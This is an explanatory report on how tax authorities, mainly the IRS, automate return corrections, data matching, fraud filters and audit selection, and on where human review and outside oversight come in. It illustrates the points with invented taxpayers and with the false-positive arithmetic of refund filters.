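# Human review and independent oversight of automated decisions in tax administration

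## Which tax decisions are automated, and where can a person intervene?

Tax administration means putting tax law into effect by registering taxpayers, receiving and checking their returns, paying refunds and collecting what people owe. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does this for federal taxes in the United States, and HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) does it in the United Kingdom. Tax authorities receive far more returns than their staff could read, so software does most of the checking, and at some points it also decides the outcome.

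An automated decision, in the narrow sense, is an outcome for a taxpayer that a system sets without a person considering the individual case. Human review means that a person examines an individual case and has the power to change the outcome. *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration* (Nathwani, 2024), a discussion paper for the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, uses a broader definition of automation, which includes any process that runs wholly or partly without human intervention, even if an official reviews the result afterwards. By that definition, nearly everything a modern tax authority does is automated. The narrow sense is more useful for following a return because it shows at which stages a person looked at the case.

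### One return, from filing to collection

Suppose that a worker, Dana, had two jobs last year, one paying $30,000 and the other $18,000. On her paper return she adds these up to $47,000, and she claims a refund of $1,500. Her bank has also reported $600 of interest under her taxpayer number. The interest is really her father's, and the bank attached the wrong number to his account. (Dana is invented, and the sums below assume that she pays 12% on the last dollars of her income.)

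At intake, software first checks whether the required fields are filled in, the taxpayer number exists and the figures add up. Most returns are now filed electronically, which lets an authority run these checks at the moment of filing. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, reports in *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) that close to 90% of personal income tax returns and 99% of value added tax (VAT) returns arrived electronically in 2023.

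Software can easily correct Dana's slip. The IRS has math error authority, a legal power to correct certain errors and assess the tax without first sending a notice of deficiency. That formal notice lets a taxpayer go to the US Tax Court before paying. The system replaces $47,000 with $48,000, and her refund falls by $120 to $1,380. HMRC has a similar power to amend a return for obvious errors such as bad arithmetic, and Nathwani classes the use of this power as mechanical.

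The next step is data matching, which compares records from different sources to find the same person or a discrepancy. The number of sources has grown. OECD's *Compliance management* (2025) lists banks, payment firms, suppliers, customers, other government agencies and foreign tax authorities, and 53% of the authorities it covers receive data from devices such as cash registers. HMRC's matching system, Connect, dates from 2010. Press reports say it holds 55 billion items of data, but Nathwani, who repeats the figure, warns that nobody has verified it. In Dana's case, the comparison finds $600 missing from her return, which would add $72 in tax. The authority can program its system to ignore a gap this small or to generate a letter proposing the extra tax. In the United States, that letter may arrive months after the refund.

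Before a refund is paid, a filter checks the return for signs of identity theft or invented wages. A filter is a rule or model that selects returns for correction, a hold or review. If the filter flags the return, the refund is held; otherwise it is paid without anyone having looked at the return. A hold doesn't settle how much tax Dana owes, so little has changed legally, but she goes without $1,380 for as long as it lasts.

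The authority may also select the return for a tax audit, in which it examines what the taxpayer reported. It can audit only a small share of returns, so software helps it choose by giving each return a risk score, a number used to rank returns by their predicted likelihood of error or fraud. The Italian revenue agency, for example, has worked since 2024 on a model that groups taxpayers by their risk of VAT evasion, according to the OECD. Dana doesn't have to do anything because of a score alone, but if an audit follows, she has to spend time on it, provide documents and perhaps pay an adviser.

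Assessment formally records the tax a person owes and turns a proposed amount into a debt. If Dana answers the letter about the interest, an employee may look at the bank's record and drop the $72. If she doesn't answer, the IRS can send a notice of deficiency and assess the tax once her deadline to go to court has passed. It can do this without anyone having to find out whose account it was.

Penalties can be almost entirely automatic. Under the UK rules that Nathwani sets out, a late income tax return incurs a £100 penalty immediately. After three months, a daily charge of £10 starts and can run for 90 days. After six months, the taxpayer owes a further £300 or 5% of the tax, whichever is higher. A person with a small tax bill who files just over six months late owes £1,300, and a system can calculate most of that from the due date and the filing date. At twelve months, dates are no longer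 enough, because the percentage depends on whether the taxpayer deliberately withheld information and any reduction depends on the quality of their disclosure.

Collection is the last stage. Software sends reminders, and if the debt remains, the authority may take money from wages or bank accounts. Some of this stage now involves prediction. Japan's National Tax Agency, for example, built a model that estimates the days and times when a person in arrears is likely to answer the phone. The OECD reports that the response rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than for calls made without AI.

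### Rules, models and the power to decide

The software at these stages differs in where its criteria come from. Some of it applies fixed rules that somebody wrote, such as charging £100 if no return has arrived by the deadline. A learned model gets its criteria from past cases. Developers supply thousands of old returns together with what auditors found in them, and a training procedure sets the weights that best separate the returns with errors from those without. With the more complex models, nobody can readily explain a particular score. An HMRC officer who had to explain one to a taxpayer would be reverse-engineering it, as Nathwani puts it, so the explanation would be uncertain.

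Some systems also make decisions while others only rank or recommend, regardless of whether their criteria are fixed or learned. The late-filing penalty is a fixed rule that decides. A fixed rule can also recommend, for example by listing every return with more than a certain amount of unreported interest for a clerk to work through. A learned model that ranks returns for audit only recommends. A learned model that decided alone would be the largest departure from existing practice because, according to Nathwani, it would replace the officer as the primary decision-maker. He thinks that if a government takes this step at all, it should do so openly, as a policy choice.

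The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the IRS's use of AI in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that in most uses aimed at tax compliance and fraud, the AI gives a risk score or a recommendation, and an IRS official reviews it and decides whether to pursue an audit or investigation. This finding describes how the process is designed but does not show how often officials depart from the AI's output. If they always follow its recommendations, the AI is in effect making the decisions.

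Much tax automation does not use AI. A computer can correct Dana's addition, make the comparison with the bank's report and count the days that determine a penalty without a model. Türkiye's tax authority sends text messages to people who have not paid VAT or stamp tax within five days of the deadline, and it sent more than 7 million in 2024. In 2023, according to the OECD, 60% of tax authorities used robotic process automation, which repeats a clerk's routine steps from a script. A simple rule that decides a case automatically can matter more to the taxpayer than a sophisticated model whose output an official can reject.

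### Four places for a person

A tax authority can have a person review every case, only flagged cases, or only cases where the taxpayer objects, or it can have a person oversee the system as a whole. The example of Dana's $600 shows how each arrangement would handle an error she didn't make.

If an official reviewed every case, they would see the bank's report next to her return before any letter went out, and might notice a second name on the account or call the bank. But this would take staff time on every return, including the great majority with nothing wrong, and the IRS receives well over 100 million individual returns a year. No authority of that size does this for ordinary wage earners.

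Reviewing only flagged cases saves most of that time, but any error the filter doesn't flag goes through as it would with no reviewers. If the IRS set its system to send mismatches above $1,000 to an employee and handle smaller ones by automatic letter, no employee would see Dana's $600 mismatch.

Under review on objection, the system acts first, and a person reviews the decision if the taxpayer objects. The bank's mistake is easy to fix once Dana writes in. But she has to receive the letter, understand it, and reply in time, and for $72 she may decide that paying is easier. The authority would then record the correction as uncontested, and it would look the same as one that was right. Fixed penalties generally work this way too, since the taxpayer can appeal only after being charged.

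A person can oversee the system as a whole rather than decide individual cases like Dana's. An analyst might trace a sample of several hundred interest letters to the accounts behind them and discover that family accounts produce many false matches. The authority could then change the matching rule for the next year, but Dana would get her $72 back only if it also reopened old cases. Strictly, this is not human review, because nobody examines an individual case with the power to change it. But where an authority lacks the resources to review every case, this is the only one of these arrangements that can reveal an error nobody flagged or contested.

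The four can be combined in any way, and one authority may use different ones at different stages. At the IRS, for instance, an official handles the cases that audit-selection models flag, while human review of math error corrections depends largely on the taxpayer objecting.

### Who oversees the system

Several bodies oversee automated decisions less directly. They differ in what prompts them to act and in whether their findings are binding.

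| Overseer | What prompts it to act | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The authority's own governance staff | A new system, or a change to an old one | Review a system before launch, hold it back or have it switched off |
| Inspector general | Its own yearly plan, a complaint or a legal duty | Obtain internal records, audit, investigate misconduct, recommend changes |
| Supreme audit institution (a national public audit office) | A request from the legislature, a legal duty or its own choice | Audit across government, report in public, recommend changes |
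| Taxpayer advocate or ombudsman | Usually a taxpayer's complaint | Take up the individual case. The US National Taxpayer Advocate can order the IRS to act or to hold off, though its top officials can overrule her. Most ombudsmen only recommend |
| Data protection authority (in the EU and the UK) | A complaint or its own inquiry | Demand information, order an authority to stop using personal data, impose fines |
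| Court | A taxpayer's appeal or lawsuit | Cancel or change the decision, and bind the authority |

Governance staff are the only overseers on this list who routinely see a system before it is used on taxpayers. At the IRS, they enforce a White House budget office rule that classes some federal uses of AI as high-impact and requires agencies to stop any that fall short of its minimum risk-management practices, as the trade news site ExecutiveGov (2026) reports. In February 2026, the IRS brought back a review of such uses by a panel of its own tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers. According to GAO, the IRS's AI governance team had meanwhile lost over three-quarters of its staff, including contractors.

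In the United States, GAO and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) are both outside auditors of the IRS. GAO belongs to the legislative branch. Representatives Terri Sewell and Linda Sánchez requested its AI review, and GAO addressed the report to them. GAO audits the whole federal government, so it can hold the IRS to practices it has seen elsewhere. TIGTA is part of the Treasury, the IRS's parent department, but is independent of the IRS. It covers only tax administration, sends its reports to the IRS Commissioner as well as to Congress, and investigates crimes by IRS employees.

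In their recent work on AI, GAO examined how the IRS lists, staffs and manages AI across the agency, while TIGTA looked at five high-impact uses already in operation. According to ExecutiveGov, TIGTA checked what the IRS had documented about the risks and data quality of each. Both bodies make recommendations and rely on publicity and Congress for leverage. They can't cancel Dana's $72 or order the IRS to rewrite a filter. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations and both of TIGTA's.

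### How much AI, and how many people

According to OECD figures, 9% of tax authorities used AI in 2016 and 69% used it in 2023, when another 24% were implementing it. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) gives a 2023 share of over 90% because it counts both groups.

For 2024, the OECD reports that 64.1% of tax authorities use AI in risk assessment and 74.4% use it to detect evasion and fraud. These appear to be percentages of the authorities that use AI, not of all authorities, because they match 25 and 29 out of 39, and neither matches a whole number out of the 58 authorities surveyed. If so, the shares of all authorities are about 43% and 50%. *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (Stenbøg, 2026), a set of slides by an OECD adviser, reports that about 44% use AI to help officials make administrative decisions and about 41% use it to recommend actions, apparently also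 as percentages of the authorities that use AI.

The IRS keeps an inventory of AI use cases, each of which applies an AI technique to a particular business need. It listed 10 in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, according to GAO, and 225 in December 2025, according to a TIGTA figure reported by ExecutiveGov. Actual growth was smaller than the increase in these counts, because the IRS had started 43 of the 126 before August 2022 but had not yet listed them, and because the federal rules on what to list changed. The inventory also has gaps. Of the 126 use cases, 77 were still in development.

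Few of the IRS's 126 AI uses in June 2025 directly affected what anyone owed. Of these, 59 served internal efficiency, such as summarising meetings or translating old computer code, and 24 served taxpayers, mostly through chatbots and voice bots. The other 43 were for compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. The AI inventory omits most automated decisions because it does not cover the fixed rules that correct sums and compute penalties. The public sees even less, because the IRS marked 65 of the 126 uses as sensitive or as research exempt from publication. GAO (2026) gives details of 57 others.

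The IRS lost staff as the list grew. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) counts 31,273 departures between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30% of the workforce, and a net fall of 28% after new hires. Among staff who review cases, the IRS lost about 33% of revenue agents, who carry out audits, and 32% of tax examiners, who process and check returns. GAO's *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the 2025 loss lower, at approximately 20%, but TIGTA breaks its figure down by programme and job. Heckman's *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (2026) reports that the IRS made more than 4,000 hires in 2026 but its headcount barely changed.

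The IRS staffing cut arguably only undid a recent expansion, though this argument is weaker for enforcement staff. TIGTA describes the remaining headcount as in line with historical levels, but also notes how fast the cuts came and how many experienced people left, according to Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*. The number of examination and collection employees rose from 20,098 at the end of fiscal 2023 to 27,217 a year later, then fell to 17,517 by January 2026, about 13% below the 2023 level, according to TIGTA figures in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

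Software that only makes recommendations is of little use without people to act on them. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might never deploy a model for ranking returns for audit, because the programme might no longer have the staff to do the audits. Other officials said that, over time, fewer audits also mean fewer known results for training the next model. A model that cannot be retrained after a change in tax law may direct the remaining auditors to the wrong returns.

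## When may a filter correct a tax return without a person looking?

By April 17, 2026, the IRS had processed about 139 million individual returns, and software handled most of them without a problem or an employee's help, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026). The Service is the National Taxpayer Advocate's office within the IRS, and it reports to Congress without the agency's prior review. When a filter finds a problem, what the IRS may do next depends on the kind of error and the source of the information that conflicts with the return.

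### What happens when a return fails a check

If an electronic return fails one of the intake checks, the IRS's system rejects it and sends back a code that identifies the problem. The rejection doesn't change the tax owed, and the taxpayer, who knows the facts, can then correct the return and send it again.

Returns that get past this point, and paper returns like Dana's, go through more checks during processing. When a return fails one, the software suspends it and adds a code that routes it to an employee. The Taxpayer Advocate Service counts 4,243,000 of these error-resolution cases in the 2026 filing season, about 3% of the returns received. Their causes include taxpayers' math errors and IRS employees' mistakes in copying paper returns. Another 1,771,000 returns could not go forward, usually because information was missing or incorrect. A further 4,662,000 would not post to the taxpayer's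 account, for example because a newly married woman had signed with a surname that didn't match her Social Security number.

Most suspended returns did not lead to a long wait for a refund, but they take staff time, and paper filing adds to it. According to TIGTA, paper accounted for 6% of individual returns and 72% of processing costs in the 2025 season.

The IRS can also correct the return, recalculate the tax and send a notice. A clerk may have seen the return before then if it carried an error code, but the law doesn't require anyone to look at it first. The IRS only has to tell the taxpayer what the error was and explain it. A clerk who does look sees only the return, because taxpayers give their side later, if they object.

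### What counts as a math error

The legal basis is subsection (b) of the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 6213*, which covers "mathematical or clerical" errors, and a later subsection lists what those are. The list began in 1976 with five categories that anyone could check by reading the return:

- wrong arithmetic
- a misread IRS table
- two entries that contradict each other
- missing information needed to support an entry
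- a deduction or credit above a fixed legal limit

Congress has added to the list many times since. It had 22 categories by 2022, and the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Restrictions applicable to deficiencies; petition to Tax Court* show that the July 2025 tax law added five more. Two of these apply when a return claims the new deductions for tips or overtime but omits a Social Security number, according to NSTP, an association of tax professionals.

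Several of the added categories depend on records outside the return. The IRS can treat a child's Social Security number as missing if it differs from the record of the Social Security Administration, which issued the number. It can also recalculate a credit if that record shows that the child is too old, or refuse a credit if the IRS's own records show that the taxpayer is barred from claiming it during that period. In each case, the software checks the return against the records of the agency responsible for the fact.

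### Sixty days to object

The IRS can assess tax immediately when it sends a math error notice, which gives the taxpayer no right to petition the Tax Court. For most other changes, the IRS must send a notice of deficiency and wait to assess the tax while the taxpayer has 90 days to petition the court, or 150 if the notice goes to an address abroad.

The taxpayer has 60 days from the date the IRS sends the notice to ask for an abatement, which cancels the assessment. If the IRS corrects Dana's addition and sends her a notice on April 1, she has until May 31 to object, however long the letter takes to reach her. If she objects in time, the IRS must cancel the $120, and she doesn't have to show that it was wrong, as NSTP points out. To charge her the $120 again, the IRS has to issue a notice of deficiency, which restores her access to the Tax Court. The IRS also can't seize property or sue to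 collect during the 60 days. That restriction helps people who owe money more than it helps Dana, because the IRS just pays her a smaller refund.

Once the deadline passes, the assessment becomes final. To contest it after that, the taxpayer usually has to pay the tax, claim a refund and, if the IRS refuses, sue in a federal district court or the Court of Federal Claims, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025). Few people would do that for $120. This hardly matters for Dana, since her addition was wrong, but the same deadline applies to someone who wrongly loses a credit of several thousand dollars.

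The $600 of interest is different because the bank's report is not part of Dana's return and unreported income is not on the list of math errors. The IRS can therefore only propose the extra $72, in an income-mismatch letter called a CP2000, and it needs a notice of deficiency if she doesn't agree. The IRS has long run its income-mismatch and math error programmes separately. In a 2008 report, it described a test of better ways to select about 300,000 mismatch cases among people claiming a credit for low earners. The test's second year produced over $500 million in extra tax and reduced credits, and the IRS made this work permanent alongside its audits and math error processing.

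A computer may generate both math error notices and mismatch letters without anyone looking at the case. The legal difference is who has to act first. After a math error notice, the taxpayer must object to get back to the ordinary procedure, whereas after a mismatch letter, the IRS must take another formal step before she owes anything. Someone who never opens her mail ends up with a debt either way, but she gets more letters and more time after a mismatch letter.

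### The custody registry

One category on the math error list, added in 2001, goes further than the others. It lets the IRS treat a parent's claim to the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) for a child as a math error if the Federal Case Registry lists that parent as noncustodial. The registry belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services and holds child support orders and custody records. The EITC is for people with low or moderate earnings and is larger for those with children. If the credit exceeds the tax they owe, the IRS pays them the difference.

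The IRS assessed the registry in 2011 and found it too unreliable for automatic correction. The credit generally requires the child to live with the claimant for more than half the year, and failing this test is the most frequent error involving children, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)*. One weakness of the registry is that a custody order shows only what a court decided on a certain date. Families may later change the arrangement without going back to court, and the order then points to the wrong parent.

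Yet the IRS kept using the registry to choose returns for audit. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) describes it as one of two key outside sources for the Dependent Database, the system the IRS uses to select most audits of credits like the EITC. The other is Kidlink, a Social Security Administration database that links parents' Social Security numbers to their newborn children's.

Kidlink has a similar weakness. A birth record can show who a child's parent is but not where the child lives ten years later, so a link between the two doesn't prove that the parent's claim is valid. A missing link is also weak evidence that a claim is false, because a grandmother raising the child may qualify for the credit even though a database of parents and newborns doesn't link her to the child.

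The Taxpayer Advocate Service's 2019 *Special Report to Congress* argues that the government has no data on such private details of family life and that many Americans wouldn't tolerate it collecting them. Of 32.9 million children claimed for the EITC for 2017, 152,893 appeared on more than one return. Software can identify these conflicts with certainty, but a person still has to work out which household each child lived in.

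### Does it matter if the refund is frozen either way?

It is arguably sensible to use weak data to choose audits but not to correct returns, because the data then only has to justify asking a question, which the taxpayer can answer before anyone decides. But being asked can be expensive for the taxpayer. GAO found that the IRS conducts most audits of these credits before it pays the refund, and that it freezes the credit until the audit ends.

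Luis is another invented taxpayer. A court gave his ex-wife custody of their son in 2019, but the boy moved in with Luis last January, and Luis claims a $3,000 credit. The registry still lists him as the noncustodial parent. The table shows what could happen to him under each procedure.

| | Math error correction | Audit before the refund |
|---|---|---|
| The $3,000 | The IRS removes it from the refund | The IRS freezes it until the audit ends |
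| What Luis must do | Object within 60 days, without proof | Send documents showing where his son lived |
| If he replies | The IRS must cancel the correction, but can still contest the credit through a notice of deficiency | An employee examines his evidence |
| If he doesn't reply | The correction becomes final | The IRS denies the credit |
| Tax Court before the loss is final | Only if he objects in time | Yes, after a notice of deficiency |

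Luis is no better off for cash with an audit than with a math error notice, and he could be worse off. EITC mail audits closed in fiscal 2018 took an average of 241 days, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. He could object to a math error notice without any evidence, although the IRS might open an audit before releasing the money. Freezing refunds in both situations is an old practice. The IRS's *EITC/Revenue Protection Strategy (RPS)*, an archived manual from 2009, has staff generally freeze both returns selected by the Dependent Database and math error cases.

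Some people wait much longer. The *Study of Tax Court Cases in Which the IRS Conceded* looked at taxpayers who went to court over the EITC before the IRS accepted that they were entitled to it. They often waited more than a year for refunds that usually came to over a quarter of their income. These cases are extreme, since all of them reached court.

The audit does give Luis legal protection. He can send in school records, an employee has to consider them, and he can go to the Tax Court if the employee gets it wrong. But this does little for him unless he replies. In fiscal years 2017 to 2022, between 25% and 36% of the audits selected by the Dependent Database closed because the taxpayer didn't respond. IRS officials told GAO that past research didn't suggest many of these people were eligible, though they accepted that some probably were. If an eligible taxpayer never replies, the audit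 has the same effect as correcting his return, even though the IRS considered the registry too weak a basis for a correction.

### The case for a wider power, and the case against

The Treasury has asked Congress several times to expand math error authority, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Continue to Limit the IRS's Use of "Math Error Authority"* (2024). The best argument for expanding it is the amount of money lost. TIGTA reports that the IRS estimated 24% of EITC payments in fiscal 2013, or $14.5 billion, were in error. For fiscal 2017, the Treasury's estimate was between 21.9% and 25.8%, which includes underpayments.

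Audits can't do much about errors on that scale. In fiscal 2018, the IRS selected about 330,000 returns for audit because of an EITC claim, little more than 1% of the returns that claimed the credit. An automatic correction needs no auditor and can stop a wrong payment before it goes out, which is cheaper than trying to recover the money from a low-income family that has spent it.

Data quality would still limit what a wider power could achieve. TIGTA recommended that the IRS obtain the complete National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of employment records, if Congress granted that power. The directory could help the IRS check claimed wages, and employer records are much better evidence of wages than custody orders are of where a child lives. But it wouldn't help with the residence test. Payment records also contain mistakes, as the bank's did in Dana's case. If Congress allowed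 the IRS to correct returns from bank reports, Dana would immediately owe tax on her father's interest and have 60 days to notice the mistake.

The National Taxpayer Advocate accepts that the authority lets the IRS fix certain mistakes quickly, but she objects that relying on it too much puts administrative convenience ahead of taxpayers' rights, chiefly the right to go to an independent court before paying. She wants Congress to limit the authority to clear-cut categories specified by law, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) repeated this recommendation in January.

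The history of the custody registry supports her view. Congress authorised corrections from this registry a decade before the IRS found that the data couldn't support them, which shows that a category can be specified by law without being clear-cut. The case for automatic correction is strong for arithmetic, missing numbers and breached limits, but much weaker when a record is only a stand-in for the fact that matters under the law.

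### Clearer notices from November 2026

A right to object within 60 days is of little use to people who can't tell what the IRS changed. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate, many notices have contained only a generic statement that the taxpayer calculated income or deductions incorrectly. Some listed several possible errors without indicating which one applied, and some left out the 60-day deadline.

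*Public Law 119–39* (2025), the Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act, which became law on November 25, 2025, sets out what the IRS must tell taxpayers when it corrects an error on their return. The IRS must describe the error in plain language and identify its type, the section of the tax code and the line of the return. It must itemise the resulting changes, and it may no longer list errors that only might apply. The last day to object must appear in bold 14-point type beside the taxpayer's address on the first page. If the IRS cancels a correction, it must also send a notice explaining the cancellation.

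Dana's notice would have to identify the wages line, itemise the changes to her income, tax and refund, and give May 31 as her last day to object. However, these rules apply only to notices sent after November 25, 2026, so the IRS can still send a vague notice until then. The Act doesn't lengthen the 60 days, shorten the list of math errors or require anyone to look at a return before the software corrects it. It also doesn't specify what happens if a notice doesn't meet the new rules.

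The Act also gave the IRS until May 2026 to set up ways for taxpayers to object in writing, electronically, by phone or in person. How much this helps depends on staffing. During the 2026 filing season, employees answered 59% of calls to the IRS's main account lines. The agency had deliberately moved employees from the phones to paperwork, where there had also been delays. In April 2025, 3.8 million letters and amended returns were waiting, including replies to math error notices, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress*.

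There is much less evidence on how often automatic corrections are wrong than on how many are made. The Advocate puts the number of math error notices at several million a year. The error-resolution count does not give the exact number of notices because it includes the IRS's own copying mistakes. Neither figure shows how many taxpayers lost money they were entitled to.

The Act may fill part of this gap. By May 2027, the IRS must begin a trial in which it sends a statistically significant share of the notices by certified or registered mail. It must then report to Congress, for each type of error, how many corrections it cancelled and whether the change in delivery affected taxpayers' responses. The cancellations will be an imperfect measure of accuracy, since the IRS must cancel even a correct adjustment if the taxpayer objects in time, and a wrong one stands if she doesn't. But if many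 more people object when the notice comes by certified or registered mail, this would suggest that taxpayers who didn't object in the past had often never seen the notice.

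## When should a fraud check stop a refund, and who releases it?

A fraud check stops a refund while the IRS finds out whether the return is genuine. Unlike a math error correction, which changes the tax, it leaves the figures on the return unchanged. In the 2026 filing season, identity-theft filters stopped 2.6 million individual returns and other fraud filters stopped 896,000, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. Together, these were about 2.5% of the returns received.

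Identity theft here means filing a return in another person's name, usually with a stolen Social Security number, to collect a refund. The other filters screen for other refund fraud, such as invented wages or withholding (the tax an employer takes out of wages in advance). TIGTA and the Taxpayer Advocate Service have published much more about the identity-theft filters than about the others.

### From the filter to the refund

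The IRS runs its identity checks through the Taxpayer Protection Program, which a return can enter by several routes, according to the staff manual update *New Tax Period Yearly Updates* (2026). Models in the Dependent Database, which also selects returns for audits of family credits, score returns for signs of identity theft. The Return Review Program, a fraud-detection system, uses filters to select others, and employees can select returns by hand. Another IRS manual update adds refunds that the agency has paid but a bank has sent back.

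The filters check for features common to confirmed cases of identity theft. TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026) lists the income and withholding claimed, the person's age and filing history, whether they had to file, and whether they are in prison. TIGTA counts 294 filters in use for 2026. For 2025, it gives 295 in one report and 76 in another, presumably because it defined a filter differently in each.

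Suppose a filter flags Dana's return and stops her $1,380 refund, which can happen without an employee looking at it. The IRS then compares the return with more data and, if this confirms that Dana filed it, releases it without contacting her. TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026) reports that the IRS resolved 955,000 selections this way in 2024 and the first eleven months of 2025. Each week, the IRS also reanalyses the flagged returns and releases those that now look unlikely to be identity theft. The IRS says it released almost 634,000 returns this way from 2023 to 2025, without establishing who had filed them.

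If the data doesn't settle the question, the IRS sends Dana a letter asking her to verify her identity and confirm the details of the return. She can do this online, by phone, in person or by mail. IRS managers told TIGTA that most people do it online, so a filter can stop a refund and a website can release it without the taxpayer dealing with an employee. For many others, the first person involved is the employee who answers the phone or works at the counter. That employee's job is to verify Dana's identity, not to judge whether the filter had a good reason to flag her.

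Once the taxpayer passes the identity check, the IRS posts the return to her account and pays the refund, unless another check stops it. If she says she didn't file the return, the IRS removes it from processing and marks her account for identity theft. It does the same if she can't prove who she is, even if the return is really hers.

### One letter, and then nothing

Until late 2020, the IRS sent taxpayers two letters. It then switched to one, except for people in disaster areas and those who ask for another copy, and still did so in December 2024, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Some Legitimate Taxpayers Did Not Receive a Tax Year 2020 Refund* (2024). The letter gives the taxpayer 30 days to reply. If nobody does, the IRS presumes that an identity thief filed the return, keeps the refund and takes no further action. It archives the return at least a year after its due date.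 No step in this process requires an employee to review the case before the taxpayer loses the refund.

The presumption is partly reasonable because a thief has good reason not to reply, but an honest person may also fail to reply because they moved, misunderstood the letter, or never received it. In a survey of people who verified late, many said they had not received a letter. The IRS destroys letters that the post office returns as undeliverable, so it discards evidence that the taxpayer may not know about the hold.

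Some of these people eventually verify their identity. The IRS archived 49,510 returns for tax year 2020 that later proved legitimate, and the people who filed them took 18 months on average to verify their identity. By October 2024, 28,230 of them had received a refund, with a median of $2,194. The IRS then still held 1.6 million archived returns for 2020, with claimed refunds of about $4.8 billion. Many of those claims were surely fraudulent, but the number is unknown.

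The Taxpayer Advocate Service tested whether reminders would get more people to verify their identity. It identified over 88,000 people whose 2020 refunds were frozen but who looked legitimate. For example, their returns for the following year had raised no suspicion, and the withholding they claimed was close to what their employers had reported. It wrote twice to a random sample of nearly 4,000 of them, offering help with the identity check. Over 7% then verified successfully, compared with 3.1% of those who got no letter.

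The effect might have been larger if the reminder had come sooner, because these people had filed more than two years earlier. Callers also heard a message that a reply could take up to four weeks. Still, about 93% of the sample hadn't passed the check even after two more letters, so reminders alone wouldn't release most of these refunds. The case for sending them is that they are cheap and don't weaken the control, because anyone who responds, including a thief, still has to pass the same identity check.

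### Why an accurate filter stops mostly honest people

A fraud filter can classify almost every return correctly even when most of the returns it stops are legitimate. If 5,000 of 1,000,000 returns are fraudulent, a filter that catches 90% of the fraudulent returns and flags 1% of the 995,000 legitimate ones will stop 4,500 fraudulent returns and 9,950 legitimate ones. About 69% of the 14,450 stopped returns are legitimate, although the filter classified 989,550 returns, or about 99%, correctly.

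This happens because legitimate returns outnumber fraudulent ones by 199 to 1, so a small percentage of the legitimate returns can outnumber a large percentage of the fraudulent ones. The filter flags 1% of legitimate returns (the false positive rate), but 69% of the returns it flags are legitimate (the false detection rate). An honest taxpayer can use the 1% to judge how likely her refund is to be held, while an employee reviewing a flagged return should start from the 69%.

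Overall accuracy is a poor guide to either. If the IRS switched this filter off, it would pay all 5,000 fraudulent refunds and still classify about 99.5% of returns correctly.

Many filters flag only the returns above a threshold, such as a minimum dollar amount or risk score. Raising the threshold stops fewer legitimate refunds but lets more fraudulent ones through. The table uses invented catch rates to illustrate this general pattern, applying three thresholds to the same million returns.

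| Threshold | Fraudulent returns caught | Fraudulent refunds paid | Legitimate returns held | Legitimate share of those held | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,800 | 200 | 29,850 | 86% | 97.0% |
| Middle | 4,500 | 500 | 9,950 | 69% | 99.0% |
| High | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1,990 | 36% | 99.7% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the high one spares 7,960 honest people a hold but lets another 1,000 fraudulent refunds through. Claims on the identity-theft returns that the IRS confirmed in 2024 and 2025 averaged about $21,000. If the additional fraudulent refunds averaged the same amount, the change would cost about $21 million, or roughly $2,600 for each person spared.

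A two-week delay does far less than $2,600 of harm, but that figure may be about right for someone who never gets the letter and loses the whole refund. The best threshold therefore depends on what happens after the filter flags a return. An authority that releases honest people's refunds quickly can justify flagging many more returns than one that leaves them waiting.

A missed fraud can hurt an innocent taxpayer too. If a thief's return in Dana's name gets through, the IRS has to sort out her account before it can process her own return. Its Taxpayer Services Division told TIGTA that resolving such a case takes about 18 months and argued that verifying one's identity is much less of a burden. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026) puts the delay at about 20 months, with more than half a million cases pending. This is a good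 reason to stop suspicious refunds, but it does little for people who never learn that they have to verify their identity.

### How often the IRS filters are wrong

The IRS's actual filters have error rates similar to those in the invented example. From 2018 to 2022, an average of 59% of the returns they selected were legitimate, with a range from 47% to 63%. The rate was 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. TIGTA took these false detection rates from the IRS's own records of how selected returns turned out. In 2024, the filters selected 2.4 million legitimate returns, about 1.4% of the 163.5 million filed, which is close to the false positive rate in the example.

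The true false detection rate is probably higher, because some people with legitimate returns don't reply. The IRS selected 4.4 million returns in 2024 and had confirmed 185,000 of them, about 4%, as identity theft by late December. Another 2.4 million were legitimate, which leaves around 1.8 million in neither group. The IRS generally learns that a return is legitimate when its own data confirms it or the taxpayer passes the check. If it counts unanswered letters as fraud, honest people who didn't reply make the filters look more accurate than they are. The missing replies also mean that the number of confirmed cases understates how much fraud the filters stop.

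One change to the filters shows the trade-off. The IRS had noticed more fraud among returns with a certain feature, redacted in TIGTA's report, so for 2024 it stopped excluding these returns from some filters. The number selected rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. By these figures, the change stopped about 114,000 more returns that proved legitimate and about 71,000 more that had not been shown to be legitimate. The IRS was still reviewing some of the cases when it supplied the data.

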